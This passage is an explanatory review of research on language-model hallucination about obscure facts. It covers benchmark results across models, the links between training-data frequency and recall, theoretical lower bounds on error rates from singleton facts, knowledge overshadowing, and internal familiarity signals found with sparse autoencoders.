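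Four of the models have published overall rates and close counterparts in IKP. The table compares their rates on invented subjects with their hallucination rates in T7.

| Model | Invented subjects (PhantomBench) | Very obscure facts (IKP, T7) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | about 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.1% | about 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.9% | about 78% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.3% | about 95% |

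The four models rank in the same order in both tests, even though the questions, prompts and graders differ and the tests may have used different versions of Mistral 7B. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the match suggests that willingness to guess is partly a stable trait of a model, not just a result of one test's wording. Jung and Gonen reach a similar conclusion by comparing invented concepts with real ones, and propose using invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones.

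The levels match less closely than the order. Mistral guessed on about a third of the questions about invented subjects, but on over three-quarters of its failures in T7. Some of the invented names are odd, such as "Octave of Florian" for a holiday, and human raters found the invented names of events, works and places less specific than rare real ones. That may make them easier to reject. A question about the opening year of a real bridge lacks that clue, because the bridge may be familiar even if the year is not.

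Jung and Gonen found that models that abstain often on invented concepts also tend to abstain relatively often on real ones. Llama 3.1 8B may therefore do well on invented subjects partly because it abstains often in general, not because it is good at telling real subjects from invented ones.

### Obscure subjects in long answers

People often ask a model to describe something rather than to give a single date or name. In a long answer, the model can avoid errors without refusing by leaving out details it is unsure of. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. It divided each group into head, torso and tail in the same way as *Head-to-Tail*, using views of the English Wikipedia page. For example, the Yangtze is in the head and the Pequonnock River in Connecticut is in the tail.

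GPT-5, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote about each subject. A smaller model split the answers into individual claims and checked each one against the subject's Wikipedia page. The share of claims with support on the page is called factual precision. These are the results for answers in English:

| Subjects | Model | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | GPT-5 | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 58% | 42% | 25% |
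| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 61% | 45% | 27% |
| Disasters | GPT-5 | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 72% | 70% | 43% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% | 70% | 42% |
| Cars | GPT-5 | 77% | 72% | 63% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 53% | 48% | 32% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 58% | 49% | 35% |

Precision fell from head to torso and again from torso to tail for every model and every kind of subject. The models were free to write shorter answers about obscure subjects, but on the whole their answers were only slightly shorter. GPT-5 made an average of 30 claims about a head river and 27 about a tail river, so its unsupported claims per answer rose from about 8 to about 14. Llama's rose from about 14 to about 22.

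An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, because pages about obscure subjects tend to be short and may omit true claims. When Braslavski and colleagues added the results of a Wikipedia search to the evidence, GPT-5's precision on rivers fell from 74% to 66% in the head and rose from 50% to 53% in the tail, which narrowed the gap from 24 points to 13. The extra material seems to have made the checker less accurate on famous rivers and more accurate on obscure ones. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the evidence, but precision was higher in the head either way.

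Braslavski and colleagues avoided this problem with a simpler check, comparing the river length in each answer with the figure in Wikidata. Llama's average error was 7% of the true length in the head, 11% in the torso and 63% in the tail. Qwen's was 3%, 21% and 80%. GPT-5's was 10%, 4% and 17%, which is much lower in the tail and shows no steady trend. GPT-5 also seems to have left out the length more often, since the comparison covers 420 tail rivers for GPT-5 and 507 for Qwen, although the same reference lengths were available for both. Wikidata also contains mistakes. For example, it lists the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia gives 156 miles.

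IKP and RiDiC define obscurity differently and ask for different kinds of answers, but both show that models do worse on obscure subjects and that larger models hold up better. This pattern in accuracy is therefore not just a result of how IKP sorts its questions. It is less certain that the claims a model chooses to make are also less reliable on obscure subjects. In *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4's precision was higher on obscure subjects than on popular ones. A model can keep its precision up by stating only what it knows, even as its coverage falls.

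### Whether errors become more severe

All of these tests count a date that is off by one year the same as an invented court case. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) instead scored each response from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication) in steps of 0.5. A score of 1 means a minor detail is wrong, and a score of 2 could mean the wrong year for a major event. Wang tested 21 open models on 10,000 questions across eight fields, including law, biology and finance, and five tiers of difficulty.

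To describe how severity is distributed, Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

**log₁₀ N(M ≥ m) = a − bm**

N(M ≥ m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. The slope b determines how quickly errors become rarer as severity increases. If b is 1, errors of severity 3 or more are a tenth as common as errors of severity 2 or more. The constant a sets the overall number of errors.

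Wang fitted this line to each model's errors in the two easiest tiers and used it to predict how many errors of severity 3 or more the model would make in the two hardest. The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 for four models and too low for the other 17. They were too low because hard questions produced more errors at every severity, by roughly the same factor. The average slope was almost the same on easy questions (0.92) and hard ones (0.96), so the share of errors that were severe barely changed.

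For example, a model that makes 90 errors of severity 2 or more and 10 of severity 3 or more on easy questions might make 180 and 20 on the same number of hard ones. Severe errors become more common because there are more errors overall, even if the typical error is no worse. This pattern holds only on average. The slope was steeper on hard questions for 11 models and on easy questions for 10, often by a substantial amount.

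Severe errors also tend to differ in type from mild ones. Three human raters sorted 519 responses by type of error. They classed 71% of responses with a severity of 0.5 to 1 as retrieval errors, such as a wrong date or name, and none as fabrications. For responses with a severity of 2 to 4, the figures were 14% and 39% respectively. The scale partly explains this difference. It defines scores of 3.5 and 4 as fabrications, so the absence of fabrications among the mild errors is largely to be expected.

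The automated scores are also noisy. Other language models did most of the scoring, and the agreement between individual judges was 0.374 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging two judges raised the reliability to 0.545, compared with 0.85 for the average of three human raters. Wang manually checked 340 responses that the judges had scored 2 and found that about a third deserved 0 or 0.5.

Wang reports each model's error rate for all tiers combined but not for each tier, so the results can't show how steeply errors rise with difficulty. The combined rates, which count any score above 0 as an error, range from about 50% to 66%. They are puzzling because some of the smallest models have rates near the bottom of that range. Qwen 2.5 7B has an error rate of 50% and DeepSeek-V3.2 has a rate of 58%, even though DeepSeek-V3.2 is far more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B in IKP. Faulty scoring may be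 responsible. The second judge often failed to return a score for small models, and in an earlier run with 4,000 questions, only 95 of Phi-3.5-mini's responses received two scores.

ErrorQuake's tiers also measure something other than rarity. A language model wrote all the questions, so few are likely to concern very rare facts, as Li found with the questions GPT-5 wrote for IKP. Much of the difficulty in the two hardest tiers comes from trap questions, which aim to provoke confident fabrication, and from questions that require combining several facts. A model might fabricate an answer to a trap question about a famous subject but make only a small error on a very obscure date. The finding that severe errors multiply along with mild ones rests on this one test and may not apply to rare facts.

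## Why models fail to learn rarely stated facts

One fact may appear thousands of times in a model's pretraining data and another only once or never. This difference in frequency is the simplest explanation for why accuracy falls on obscure facts, but testing it requires access to the training data, which researchers have only for some open models. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran an influential early test in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, using models that included the BLOOM family, the largest of which has 176 billion parameters.

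### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal and colleagues used software that recognises the names of people, places and things to count the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Searching for exact wordings would have missed most documents that state the fact, because it can be worded in many ways. For a question about the city where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

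Counting the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer gives only a rough estimate of how many state the fact. The researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Still, this count predicted accuracy better than counting mentions of the subject or the answer alone. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy had no correlation with how many documents mentioned the subject. A model can therefore train on many documents about a person without learning a fact that few of them state.

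To check whether questions about rare facts are harder for some other reason, Kandpal and colleagues measured how accurately people answered questions when given the relevant Wikipedia text. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions are not harder in themselves. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a large web corpus and once on the same corpus without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply lowered accuracy on questions that originally had many. It made little difference on questions that originally had few, which both models mostly got wrong. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but that is unlikely to explain a drop concentrated on the questions that lost the most documents.

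### Which facts current models know

Li's analysis of IKP covers much newer models. Li could not count training documents for most of them, and instead compared the share of models that answer each question correctly with public measures of prominence.

For the Wikidata questions, this share correlated at 0.50 with the log of the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the subject. Li had English page views for 78 of these questions, and for those the share correlated at 0.77 with page views. In a regression that included page views, the number of language editions added almost nothing. Li suggests that page views track how much English text discusses a subject, while the number of editions shows only how widely Wikipedia covers it.

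Prominence helps models learn names more than dates, and for dates the benefit levels off. Models got years right 53% of the time for subjects in 6–15 language editions and 47% of the time for those in 16 or more, though the second group had only 39 questions. Li argues that this happens because most documents about a famous subject name it without giving the date.

Some kinds of date appear in text much more often than others. Models' accuracy on founding years was about 20 percentage points higher for journals than the number of language editions would predict, and 31 points lower for towns and other places. Li points out that bibliographies constantly pair journals with dates. A town's founding year is often in a single section of its Wikipedia page, and most other mentions of the town are about things like weather, sport or transport.

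The pattern is similar for computer scientists. On average, 7% of models recognised researchers with fewer than 100 citations, and 59% recognised those with at least 10,000. But citations and the h-index, a related measure, together explain only about 35% of the variation between researchers. Li attributes much of the rest to widely used artifacts, such as software tools, whose tutorials and documentation repeat their creators' names. Researchers associated with a tool that had at least 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or with a dedicated Wikipedia page, had recognition rates of at least 86%, compared with an average of 34% for others with similar citation counts.

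The 86% figure looks too neat, because one of Li's own examples falls below it. Psaras, a researcher with 318 citations who is associated with the widely used file-sharing system IPFS, has a recognition rate of 69%. This is still far above the 16% average for researchers with 100–499 citations. Models also recognised researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as those with distinctive names (23% compared with 45%), even after Li controlled for citations. A model may have trouble connecting a paper to the right person when many people share a name, but some of these questions may also have been ambiguous.

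Li concludes that a model's ability to learn a fact depends on its "effective mention frequency", the number of training documents that state the fact about the right subject in a form the model can retrieve. This fits the experiments by Kandpal and colleagues. But Li did not measure this frequency directly, so the IKP results are consistent with the explanation but do not test it.

### How much a model can store

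A model's size limits how many facts it can hold. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) tested this with controlled sets of facts, each made up of a subject, a relationship and an object, such as the USA, capital and Washington D.C. The models stored at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

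Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random data, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Their figure measures raw storage, while the lower one measures facts that a model can use to answer questions.

Models seem to have more than enough capacity for rare facts. A founding year takes about 9 bits, or 4.5 parameters at 2 bits per parameter, so a 7-billion-parameter model could in principle store about 1.6 billion founding years. Yet far larger models get the founding year of Eliot, Maine wrong.

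A model has limited capacity, which founding years must share with everything else in the training data, including grammar, computer code and much better-known facts. A model also usually needs many exposures to a fact to store it reliably. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Kandpal and colleagues note that developers generally prefer to train for about one pass, so a fact stated in one document appears about once in training. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more data than the models could memorise, the models memorised less of it and began to learn general patterns instead.

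### Why accuracy grows with the logarithm of size

Suppose the training data contain a billion different facts, and the second most common appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. This is a simple version of Zipf's law, which roughly describes how often words appear in text. Suppose also that a model stores the most common facts first. The table shows the share of all mentions that the stored facts account for.

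| Facts stored | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 68% |
| 10 million | 78% |
| 100 million | 89% |
| 1 billion | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in storage adds about 11 percentage points. If a test asked about facts in proportion to how often they appear, accuracy would therefore rise in a straight line with the logarithm of a model's size. The gains are small because each new batch of facts is rarer than the last. (Li gives a similar argument, but has the number of stored facts growing logarithmically. In this example that number grows in proportion to size, and only the share of mentions grows logarithmically.)

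Overall IKP accuracy follows such a line, rising by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Model size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy among the 93 open models in Li's fit. Benjamin and Lawrence checked an earlier version of the analysis and found a slope of around 15 points in every reasonable subset of models they tried.

However, the size of this slope depends largely on the test's design. IKP has the same number of questions in each tier and does not sample facts by how often they appear. Li sorted the questions so that Qwen 2.5 0.5B would get one of the seven tiers right and Kimi K2.5, about 2,000 times larger, would get five right. That is a rise of 57 percentage points over 3.3 tenfold increases in size, or about 17 points per tenfold increase, close to the measured slope of 16. Sorting the questions with models of other sizes would probably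 have produced a different slope.

The logarithmic pattern also appears in tests without this design. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues found an almost perfectly straight line between BLOOM models' accuracy and the logarithm of their size. Extending that line, they estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who can read the relevant text. That is over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, too far beyond the data for a reliable forecast, and elsewhere the paper gives 10¹⁵ parameters as an example. Even at the lower figure, relying on size alone to learn rare facts would require a model over five thousand times as large as the largest BLOOM model.

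Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters to produce each word. Their total number of parameters explains 67% of the variation in IKP accuracy, while the number in use at one time explains 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence think this gap is partly a statistical artifact, because the number in use varies little between models. They still conclude that a mixture with 600 billion parameters in total is about as good at recalling facts as an ordinary model of that size.

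### Little change over time

Newer small models often match older, larger ones on reasoning tests. The "densing law" describes this trend. In the version Li tested, the parameters needed for a given level of performance halve every 3.5 months. If factual recall followed this law, IKP accuracy at a fixed model size would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). By comparison, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size.

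Benjamin and Lawrence also found no clear trend after controlling for the developer and model family. This rules out progress on these facts at anything like the pace of the densing law, but slower progress is still possible. A gain of 0.33 points a month would be 4 points a year, about as much as making a model 80% larger. IKP also counts an abstention as a failure, so if newer models abstain more often, they could know more facts without scoring higher.

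Li also used the fitted line in reverse to estimate the sizes of closed models from their accuracy, but these estimates are much less reliable. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion after removing ambiguous questions and correcting the scoring. They present this figure as evidence that the method is unreliable, not as GPT-5.5's true size. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Very few open models have a trillion parameters or more, so the line is based on little data in that range.

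Post-training can distort estimates of a model's size that are based on its accuracy. A version of Llama that Nvidia trained further has 70 billion parameters, but the estimate was about 490 billion. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion, but the estimate was about 18 billion. Li suspects this estimate was low because the model often refuses to answer.

### From judging statements to producing them

A larger model could store more of the facts in its training data. But Kalai and colleagues prove that certain errors would remain even if a model had unlimited storage and training data free of falsehoods.

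A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes errors, and neither does a model that only repeats documents from its training data. But both would do badly at the goal of pretraining, which is to assign realistic probabilities to text, including text the model hasn't seen. The proof concerns models that do reasonably well at this.

It begins with a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the statements in the task are true and come from the same source as the training data. The other half are false, chosen at random from all plausible false statements. A classifier has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as one, by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues then prove that:

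**error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ**

The error rate is the probability that the model produces a false statement. |V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually much smaller than |E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training source give to the statements labelled valid.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model produces errors. Suppose the classifier labels a tenth of the false statements valid. The model must give each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it produces one of them more than 10% of the time.

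Suppose the classifier labels some true statements invalid, and these make up a tenth of what the training source produces. If δ is zero, the model must also give statements below the threshold a total probability of 10%. Only a little of this, at most |V|/|E|, can go to true statements, because there are few of them and each has a low probability. The rest must go to false statements. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the task.

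For questions, the same argument applies to the possible answers. Each person's birthday has 364 wrong dates, ignoring leap years, so the threshold is 1/364. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and assigns probability 1/365 to each date. These probabilities are all below the threshold, so the classifier labels every date invalid. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes its misclassification rate 50%. There are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364. δ is zero because no date's probability is above the threshold. The minimum error rate is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

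### Arbitrary facts and the singleton rate

Language models make few spelling mistakes because spelling has patterns they can learn from examples. Birthdays have almost no patterns, so knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out the next person's. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary, and in their theorem the correct answer to each question is a random choice from a fixed set, independent of the answers to other questions.

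The singleton rate is an estimate of how often a model will have to guess at arbitrary facts. It is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples. It comes from Good–Turing estimation, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

Good–Turing estimation applies to any random sample. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the catch, the method estimates a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. This is because any of the 100 butterflies was equally likely to be caught last, and the last one belonged to a new species only if no other butterfly in the catch shared its species. That is true of 20 of the 100.

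The butterfly estimate also applies to birthdays. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Twenty million people's birthdays appear once, and the other 80 million statements repeat the birthdays of 5 million better-known people. The singleton rate is the share of statements that give a birthday found nowhere else in the data, so it is 20 million divided by 100 million, or 20%, even though 80% of the people have birthdays that appear only once. If someone asks about a birthday drawn from the same source, there is about a 20% chance that the training data never included it. If the model always guesses in those cases, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, for an overall error rate of just under 20%.

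The theorem makes this estimate precise. With a probability of at least 99%,

**error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term accounts for random variation in the sample, and it matters a lot when N is small. The table shows the minimum error rate for birthdays when the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero.

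| Birthday statements in the training data | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 percentage points | 0% (no guarantee) |
| 1 million | 12 percentage points | 8% |
| 100 million | 1.5 percentage points | 18% |

Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum. With 100 million statements, one method would have an error rate of about 20% or less, so the lower bound can't be much higher.

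This theorem guarantees errors about people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. It uses birthdays that appear once (singletons) only to estimate how common missing birthdays are. A model with enough storage could memorise every singleton and still make these errors. Real models probably fail to learn many singletons too, which would cause more errors.

The theorem also assumes that questions follow the same distribution as the training data, in which Einstein's birthday comes up far more often than a local official's. IKP has many questions about rare facts, so a model's error rate on it can be much higher than its singleton rate.

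### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes that the training data contain only true statements and that each fact can be written in only one way. Real data contain mistakes and state facts in many ways, so Kalai and colleagues expect more errors in practice. They also expect more errors if users ask different questions from those in the training data.

The assumption that facts are arbitrary is more important. If a model can work out an answer from a pattern, it may still answer correctly when the fact is missing from its training data. A town's founding year is close to arbitrary, but its country often isn't, because the town's name may be a clue. The bound is also weaker when there are few possible answers. With 20 wrong answers, the 2/|E| term lowers the minimum error rate by 10 percentage points. For true-or-false questions, which have one wrong answer, that term is 2, so the formula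 gives no minimum above zero.

The bound also depends on δ being small, which is likely after pretraining. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, a penalty that is large when the model gives a low probability to text that occurs. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ isn't zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by a single factor, to raise or lower them, would reduce this loss. Training should therefore make δ small. They also cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

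This is why the bound applies to base models and does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that knows every birthday in the example's training data and answers "I don't know" about everyone else never makes an error. The training source would have given a date in the 20% of cases where this model abstains, so δ is 0.2. Subtracting δ from the singleton rate leaves zero, so the theorem no longer guarantees any errors. Post-training can move a model towards abstaining, though Kalai and colleagues argue that common grading methods discourage it.

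### Tests of the theory

Researchers have tested the theory mainly by creating training data with different singleton rates. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can combine parts of different records, for example by giving a film the wrong director. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%.

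The hallucination rate rose only half as steeply as the singleton rate. This is consistent with the theory, because the lower bound on hallucination is the singleton rate minus miscalibration, and Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose too.

They then fine-tuned four small language models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Here too, training data with fewer singletons led to fewer false biographies. In one experiment, they repeated 5% of the smallest T5 model's training examples ten times near the end of training. This made the model less well calibrated and reduced its hallucinations by roughly 40%, as the theory allows. But repeating examples late in training made GPT-2 hallucinate more, while repeating them early reduced its hallucinations by 8–10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots, so the 40% reduction may not carry over to them.

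These hallucination rates are for biographies that the models wrote without a prompt. A model can lower such a rate by writing more often about people it knows well, which would not help a user who asks about a particular person. When Miao and Kearns asked the T5 model to complete specific facts, its accuracy stayed about the same after the intervention, while ordinary training continued to improve it slowly.

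Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied missing facts that are not arbitrary. They fine-tuned two larger open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose a material's chemical formula from its elements and properties. A singleton here is a combination of elements that appears once in the training data. Models trained on more singletons correctly identified more materials that were added to the database after the training data were collected. The pattern held when the researchers kept the number of different combinations constant.

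For gpt-oss-20b, they also measured errors on held-out materials from the same version of the database. More singletons led to more correct new formulas and more false ones. This supports the link between singletons and statements that go beyond the training data, but also shows that such statements can be true. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and that true statements are extremely rare. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that under those assumptions a model would almost never discover anything. The assumptions suit birthdays better than chemistry, where known materials give clues about new ones.

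Calibration also mattered in this test. When gpt-oss-20b trained on the same examples three or five times in the second stage of fine-tuning, its calibration worsened as the singleton rate rose, and extra singletons no longer led to more discoveries.

None of these experiments controlled the singleton rate throughout the pretraining of a large model. Miao and Kearns used small models, and Uzunoglu and colleagues used models that had already learned a great deal from other data. The results support the direction of the relationship, but they can't show what share of a commercial chatbot's errors it explains.

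### Which wrong answer a model gives

The theory predicts how many errors a model makes, but not what they are. *Innovation* (2026), another paper that builds on it, likewise focuses on the total probability that a model gives to false statements. Models with the same total can behave very differently. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, a model that picks a random date for every birthday it doesn't know is wrong about 99.7% of the time, and so is one that always answers 1 January, but only the second habit would lead several models to the same wrong answer.

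The theorem also does not cover popular misconceptions and other errors that a model learns from its training data. Kalai and colleagues list false training data as a separate cause of errors.

Models from different developers may well lack many of the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each trivia question in each of five text collections. The counts from different collections had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that was rare in one collection was usually rare in the others, even though different groups had assembled them. Models trained on such data would tend to fail on the same questions, but they could still give different wrong answers.

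## How a model produces a wrong answer when it lacks the fact

Suppose someone asks a model when Eliot, Maine, was founded, and the model never learned that the year is 1810. It can still infer that the answer should be a year, probably in the seventeenth, eighteenth or nineteenth century, when most New England towns were founded. A guess of 1790 fits, so it looks like a recalled fact.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced part of this process in Google's Gemma 2 models, using questions about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A model processes text in a series of layers. The early layers combine the words of a name into one internal representation. Later layers extract the attribute the question asks for from that representation and move it to the position where the answer begins. The model then scores the possible next fragments of text, and one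 fragment still scores highest even if the later layers have extracted no founding year for Eliot. Unless that fragment begins a refusal, the model will probably write a year.

Many models write a year in pieces, some of them one digit at a time, and this can keep a model from giving the year it rates most likely. For example, a model might give years in the 1700s a combined probability of 55% and years in the 1800s 45%, with 1820 the most likely single year at 10%. If it picks the most likely digit at each step, it writes 1 and then 7, which rules out 1820. Its answer will be a year in the 1700s, even though it gave each of those years a lower probability than 1820.

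### Why the wrong answers are plausible

A model's chance of guessing correctly depends on the kind of answer. A model that doesn't know a founding year will nearly always guess wrong, but one that doesn't know a capital can name the country's largest city and will often be right. This may explain part of the gap Li found between error rates on founding years (37–47%) and capitals (under 1%), though capitals are also far better known.

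In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers about four kinds of fact. They drew 500 facts of each kind from the FactNet dataset, which links facts in Wikidata to the Wikipedia passages that state them, and asked GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B about them without supplying any documents. For questions about English-language facts, GPT-4o's wrong-answer rate was 34% for dates, 32% for relationships between people or organisations, 17% for measurements and 13% for locations. It refused 2–3% of questions of every kind, so a greater willingness to guess at dates can't explain the differences. The number of possible answers can't fully explain them either, because a measurement can take as many values as a date.

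They also sorted the wrong answers by type:

| Type of error | Share of wrong answers | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Entity confusion | 34% | Giving Eliot the founding year of a neighbouring town |
| Date substitution | 28% | Giving the year someone died instead of the year they were born |
| Value distortion | 24% | Giving a river's length in the right units but with the wrong number |
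| Other | 14% | Giving a value with no clear source |

In the first two types, which make up 62% of the errors, the answer often seems to be a true fact about something else. Eliot's neighbour Kittery became a town in 1647, so a model that answers 1647 for Eliot may have mixed up the two. But a model that has learned only that Eliot is an old town on the Maine coast could also produce 1647 as a plausible colonial date. The labels describe how a wrong answer relates to the facts, so they give only limited evidence of how the model produced it.

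### When a common association displaces a rare one

A model can also give the wrong answer because a similar but more common fact overrides the right one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this knowledge overshadowing. In one of their examples, the open model OLMo 7B listed Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio when asked for outstanding female AI scientists. Both are prominent AI scientists, but they are men, so the answer fits only the "AI scientists" part of the question.

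To test whether imbalance in the training data causes such errors, researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts. In a simple version, five statements describe different events in Dubai and one describes an event in Istanbul. The researchers then ask where the Istanbul event took place and check whether the model answers Dubai. Every statement is true within the experiment, so a wrong answer can't come from a false source.

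Their measure, the relative hallucination rate, is:

**R = HR / RR**

HR is how often the model wrongly gives the common answer to the question about the rare case. RR is how often it gives the common answer when that answer is right. R is HR divided by RR, which adjusts for models that have not learned even the common answer well. If a model answers Dubai 90% of the time when Dubai is right, and wrongly answers Dubai for the Istanbul event 45% of the time, R is 50%.

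These are the results for questions about when invented events happened:

| Model | 10 common statements to 1 rare | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46% | 50% | 59% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 43% | 55% | 59% |
| Phi-2 2.8B | 23% | 38% | 43% | 50% |
| GPT-J 6B | 24% | 29% | 35% | 46% |
| Pythia 410M | 17% | 19% | 22% | 26% |

The rate rose with the imbalance in every model. In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, which contain no real-world knowledge that could affect the result. They found that the rate rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the imbalance:

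**R = α log(P / P_c)**

P is the number of common statements for each rare one, α sets how steeply the rate rises, and P_c is a constant that shifts the line up or down. The line can't keep rising indefinitely, because a model can't give the common answer more than 100% of the time. Within the range tested, the formula used constants taken from the random sequences to predict the rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, with an average relative error of 8%. For a true rate of 50%, an error of that size would mean a prediction of 46% or 54%.

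The rate also rises when the common and rare cases share a larger proportion of the question's words. The paper's example, "A famous singer in North Korea is", has seven tokens, and only "singer" rules out the country's best-known politician. One model answered Kim Jong Un. A question about Eliot's founding year has the same problem, since little more than the name distinguishes it from a question about any other town in Maine.

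Zhang and colleagues also conclude that larger models overshadow rare facts more. Their experiments measure competition between statements whose frequencies are fixed. IKP tests something different, which would explain why its finding that larger models do better on obscure facts seems to conflict with theirs. The evidence for an effect of size is also weaker than the evidence for an effect of imbalance. In the 2024 experiments with random sequences, the average rate for five Pythia models stayed between 77% and 82%, although the largest was about 17 times the size of the smallest. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B averaged about 90%, but they differ from Pythia in more than size.

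An overshadowed fact may still be in the model's weights. The 2025 paper tests this by masking one word of a question at a time. If masking a word barely changes the model's predictions, the model was probably ignoring it. The method then lowers the score of each answer that the model would have given without that word:

**new score = log p(answer | full question) − log p(answer | question with the word masked)**

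For example, LeCun would score highly whether or not the question included "female", so the subtraction would remove most of his advantage. On random sequences, the subtraction raised the share of correct answers from 21% to 47% for Llama 2 7B and from 22% to 50% for Mistral 7B. The method adds no facts, and a model can't work out a random sequence from general knowledge, so the models must have stored many of the rare answers they had failed to give.

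It is less clear how often this happens with real rare facts. The 2025 paper's fine-tuning experiments repeated every training example 40 times, including the rare statements. A town's founding year may appear in so few documents that the model never stores it, so there is no stored fact for a more common one to overshadow.

### A familiar name with a missing fact

A model could avoid many of these errors if it could detect that it lacked the fact. Ferrando and colleagues found that models have internal signals for whether a name is familiar. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many separate signals, only a few of which are active at once. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for signals active almost exclusively for one group.

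Some of these signals worked for all four kinds of subject. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active for LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for an invented basketball player, Wilson Brown, and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The signals were clearest in the middle layers. In a further check, the signals for unknown names were active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

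The signals also affect whether the model answers. Artificially strengthening the unknown-name signal made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. Removing the signal from the model's weights made it refuse far less often. Strengthening the known-name signal reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to describe. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

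Part of the explanation is that the later layers that extract a subject's attributes attend more to its name if the name is familiar. Strengthening the unknown-name signal reduced that attention even for known subjects, which would make their facts harder to retrieve.

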